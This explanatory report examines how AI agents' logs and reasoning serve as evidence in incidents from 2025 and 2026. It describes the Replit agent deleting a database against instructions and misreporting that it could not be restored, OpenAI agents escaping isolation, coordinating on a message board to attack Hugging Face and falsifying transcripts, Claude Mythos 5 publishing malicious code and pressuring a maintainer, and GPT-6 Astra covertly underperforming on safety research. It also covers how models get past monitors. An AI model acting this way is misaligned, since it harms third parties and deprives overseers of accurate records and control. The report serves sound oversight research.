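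Companies may object that an agent's instructions and tools reveal how their business works. That is a good reason not to publish logs, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator. The amended AI Act requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises many agents whose developer also built the underlying model, to protect business secrets when it gives others access to its files. Crash reports to NHTSA already have similar protection. A company can also deposit a hash of its logs with an outside party without revealing a trade secret.

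Agent logs are much easier to store than to review. If a company's agents took 200,000 actions a day, and each action produced two entries at the draft's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes per entry, six months of logs would take up less than 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. At one minute per action, a person would need more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 eight-hour shifts, to review a single day's logs.

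In the discussion of *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung argued that supervising every action could make agents useless, and that human reviewers can become desensitized. He noted that regulators do not review every keystroke of every bank employee. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source logging tool called Vaara, replied that banks score every transaction by computer and send only a small fraction to people. If software flagged 0.5% of the actions in the example, two people could review most of the flagged actions in a day.

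Sirkkavaara's approach is practical, but it depends on the software flagging the right actions. He argues that a company can set the share of actions it flags, with statistical guarantees. Such guarantees usually assume that future actions will resemble past ones, and an attacker who takes over an agent with hidden instructions will try to break that assumption. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of unflagged actions. Wehrung added that nobody should have to trust secret monitoring software, and Sirkkavaara agreed that it should be open to inspection.

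Wehrung and Sirkkavaara disagreed more about where oversight should start. Wehrung wanted companies to justify an agent's powers before it acts, for example by explaining why it needs permission to read, export and delete the same data. Sirkkavaara answered that without evidence of what agents actually do, this would be "governance-by-affidavit". Companies need both the justification and the evidence, but limiting permissions comes first. It also reduces the work of review, because reviewers don't have to check the log for deletions if the agent can't delete anything.

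## What agents' records showed in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, it deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

Lemkin then questioned the agent, and he could check some of its answers against the state of the system. It admitted deleting the data, and the empty database confirmed this. It also told him that nobody could restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. The agent said it had deleted the data because it panicked. No record could confirm or refute that, and a language model can produce a plausible human excuse whenever it is asked for one.

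Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate live databases from development databases. The case was easy to investigate because one person was watching one agent. In the incidents of 2026, agents worked for hours or days without close supervision, and investigators had to reconstruct the agents' actions from records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

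In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was recording its agents but did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

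OpenAI had transcripts of each agent's commands, their results and the agent's written reasoning. It also had the message board, which the agents had set up on an OpenAI server meant for distributing software packages. Hugging Face had its own server logs, from which its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company reconstructed the agents' activity itself and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

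The two companies' records agree on at least one important point, as a fuel receipt might match a driver's log. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents losing their access at that time.

### How METR counted the agents

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The first number is more reliable than the second.

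OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 transcripts, most of which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out whether any were missing, the investigators drew messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. When OpenAI repeated the test with more messages, it estimated that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could not have measured the gap from the transcripts alone.

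OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location, and found 1,196. METR repeated its test with 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone justifies slightly less confidence, because one unexplained message in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 94.6%. Still, the count of 1,200 cannot be far wrong. The transcripts had gaps, so METR thought they covered only a little over 90% of what happened on the board.

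To count the attackers, METR had an AI model read every transcript and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help, such as by looking for exposed passwords. A stricter definition would give a number below 700. METR also warned that the model made mistakes, and its staff could check only some of the results.

The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so METR estimated it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. METR tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but one was wrong by about nine hours. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check.

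### Why the agents joined the attack

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the exercises. METR later concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a correct answer. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the text improperly, although OpenAI was not using such a check.

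The agents' written reasoning is the direct evidence of their motives. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and listed every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other attempts at the task | 89 |
| Getting credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
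| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents gave both of the first two reasons, so these counts don't show which mattered more. METR's conclusion depends on a second classification by the AI model, this time of each agent's main motive. The model classified the main motive as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and it acknowledged that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

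The agents' situation is better evidence for METR's reading. They could already produce correct answers, so they had little to gain from stealing them. Information about the scorer would have helped with the obstacle they thought remained. This makes METR's conclusion plausible for the group, but it doesn't establish what any particular agent was trying to get.

There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Many of the agents had written down what they knew, whereas in the aviation cases the hardest thing to prove was that a mechanic knew an entry was false. METR also searched for agents that considered warning a human. It found between three and six, but none that gave a warning.

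### Tampering with the transcripts

Many agents tried to falsify their own transcripts because they feared the imaginary scorer. At least 96 succeeded in making a transcript show a result that the command beside it had not produced. This affected more than 7% of the transcripts METR examined. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that all the cases they saw were tests that were easy to notice. In one, the output was "SPOOFTEST" where the command should have printed "REAL".

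A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written. METR found no case in which an agent used the method for a larger deception, but it could not rule one out, since a good forgery would be hard to spot. Agents also edited some log files they could reach. Those edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

The message board is also imperfect evidence. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over computers running the system that hosted it. METR thought the agents had probably not altered the messages, because every attempt it saw had failed and they had little reason to. Nineteen agents had published keys that let others verify their signatures on messages, but the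 investigators had no comparable way to check that the transcripts OpenAI gave them were complete, and relied partly on the company's word.

The volume of material was also a problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change with an innocent description.

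METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Some AI systems do falsify this kind of work. In July 2026, Anthropic, another AI developer, presented a case in which models falsified the labels used for monitoring AI. METR could have reduced the risk of collusion by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's transcripts

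After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models could reach the internet.

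Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts that included the records of a fourth incident, which Anthropic had kept since January. The company found this incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

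In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The transcripts supported this, since the models repeatedly wrote that the internet around them was simulated. But after further investigation, the company concluded that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

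The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic tested the model's explanation in several ways:

- **Showing the evidence out of context.** Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident separately, and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.
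- **Changing the evidence and running the model again.** Just before the model committed to the attack, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.
- **Telling the model directly.** A line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

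If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, the model should have attacked less often when it acknowledged the target might be real. Anthropic concluded instead that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. This conclusion is more convincing than the July account because it draws on what the model did when researchers changed its situation. It is still an inference, since an edited transcript starts partway through an attack and the model may continue partly because it has already started.

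Reruns can also show whether good behavior was typical. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. The log looked reassuring and contained no sign of how unusual this decision was. When Anthropic reran the model many times from that point, for up to ten actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs, though it might have stopped later in some of the others.

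### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident during a test it was running, so it did not have to ask a company for the agents' records. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28, 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The first warning came from network traffic, which did not depend on the agents' descriptions of their work.

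Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that investigators identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK security institute said it knew of no real-world harm. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

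The log recorded Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer, but the model might have attacked him because it thought he was fictional. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario with different information. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

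Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, but the replay doesn't rule it out. The model may not have believed what the researchers told it, and in the replay it would have been right to doubt them. Anthropic's result with the unambiguous line suggests the wording and timing of a warning matter. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may disappear when a model thinks its situation is real.

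### Doing worse work without saying so

The agents in those incidents took actions that a log could capture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a problem that leaves much less evidence. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles while helping with some safety research.

A complete and accurate action log can fail to show whether an agent held back or lacked the skill to do a task. Suppose an agent tries a method, gets an error, drops the method and reports that it is not feasible. The commands really ran and the error was real, but an agent that was trying hard and lacked the skill could leave the same log. The two agents differ in what they could have done next, which the log doesn't record.

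OpenAI exposed the problem by giving the model matched coding tasks described in two ways. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, which makes it less likely that the safety versions were harder.

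Suppose each version had 1,000 graded items. The model would complete 160 in the capabilities version and 100 in the safety version. If the framing accounts for the difference, it explains only about 60 of the 900 failures in the safety version, or one in 15. A reviewer reading a single failed attempt would have little chance of telling whether the framing caused it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

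The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A refusal would also have been an honest record, like a truck driver's log that shows a violation. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

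### How often agents misreport their work

Replit's agent made a false statement about its own work, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. For the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025, OpenAI measured deception on a large scale, using an automated monitor that checked the models' reasoning and answers in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Deception included a model claiming to have done something it had not done. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5.

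Those models are now old, and most of the conversations did not involve an agent working alone for hours. The rates also depend on the monitor, which could miss a false claim if the reasoning gave no sign of it. A better test for agents would compare each claim with the action log.

Misreporting about beliefs is harder to measure, because a model's answers can depend on how the question is asked. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the test's operators would not read. Sometimes they asked a model that had admitted a possible risk why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

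### Written reasoning as evidence

Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, often called the chain of thought. METR could hardly have studied the agents' motives without it. The agents were surprisingly candid in this reasoning, given how much effort they put into falsifying other parts of their transcripts. METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on this reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to expect a scorer to judge it.

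An agent's written reasoning is most convincing when it counts against the agent, as when an agent writes that its target is off limits and then attacks it. Reasoning that excuses the agent is weaker evidence. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded that nobody was in danger. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably.

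AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, and recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. AISI concluded that no other monitoring method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

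An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, suggests why this may continue. It found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Companies keep improving pretraining because it makes models generally more capable, so models may get better at unwritten reasoning even if nobody wants them to.

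When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a blank or innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would have been for an earlier model, though the model may still write honestly about what it is doing. This makes experiments such as the matched tasks and reruns more useful, because they can reveal a difference in behavior that the model never wrote down.

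### Who controlled access to the logs

In most of these cases, the company whose model had misbehaved also held the most important records.

| Case | Who held the main records | How far outsiders could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit, though the customer could inspect the database | The customer tested the agent's claims and published the results |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI for the transcripts, Hugging Face for its server logs | METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI |
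| Claude's four incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to a METR investigation |
| UK test | AISI | The institute was independent of the models' developers |

METR's access at OpenAI improved during the investigation. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and it provided the larger set of transcripts on the second return visit. It also provided the agents' reasoning without redactions, answered questions and took part in the checks that showed how incomplete the first set was.

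But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could study, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

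LessWrong readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed about how much OpenAI's influence over the report mattered. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR again. Another thought the investigation was limited but still much better than having only the company's account. That view is fairer to the findings, since METR published several that embarrassed OpenAI and explained the weaknesses in its own evidence. But the arrangement does limit METR's independence, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next investigation.

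Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. All of this is voluntary. METR acknowledged that while drafting and editing the OpenAI report, it had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB does not face that problem because an airline cannot decline a crash investigation.
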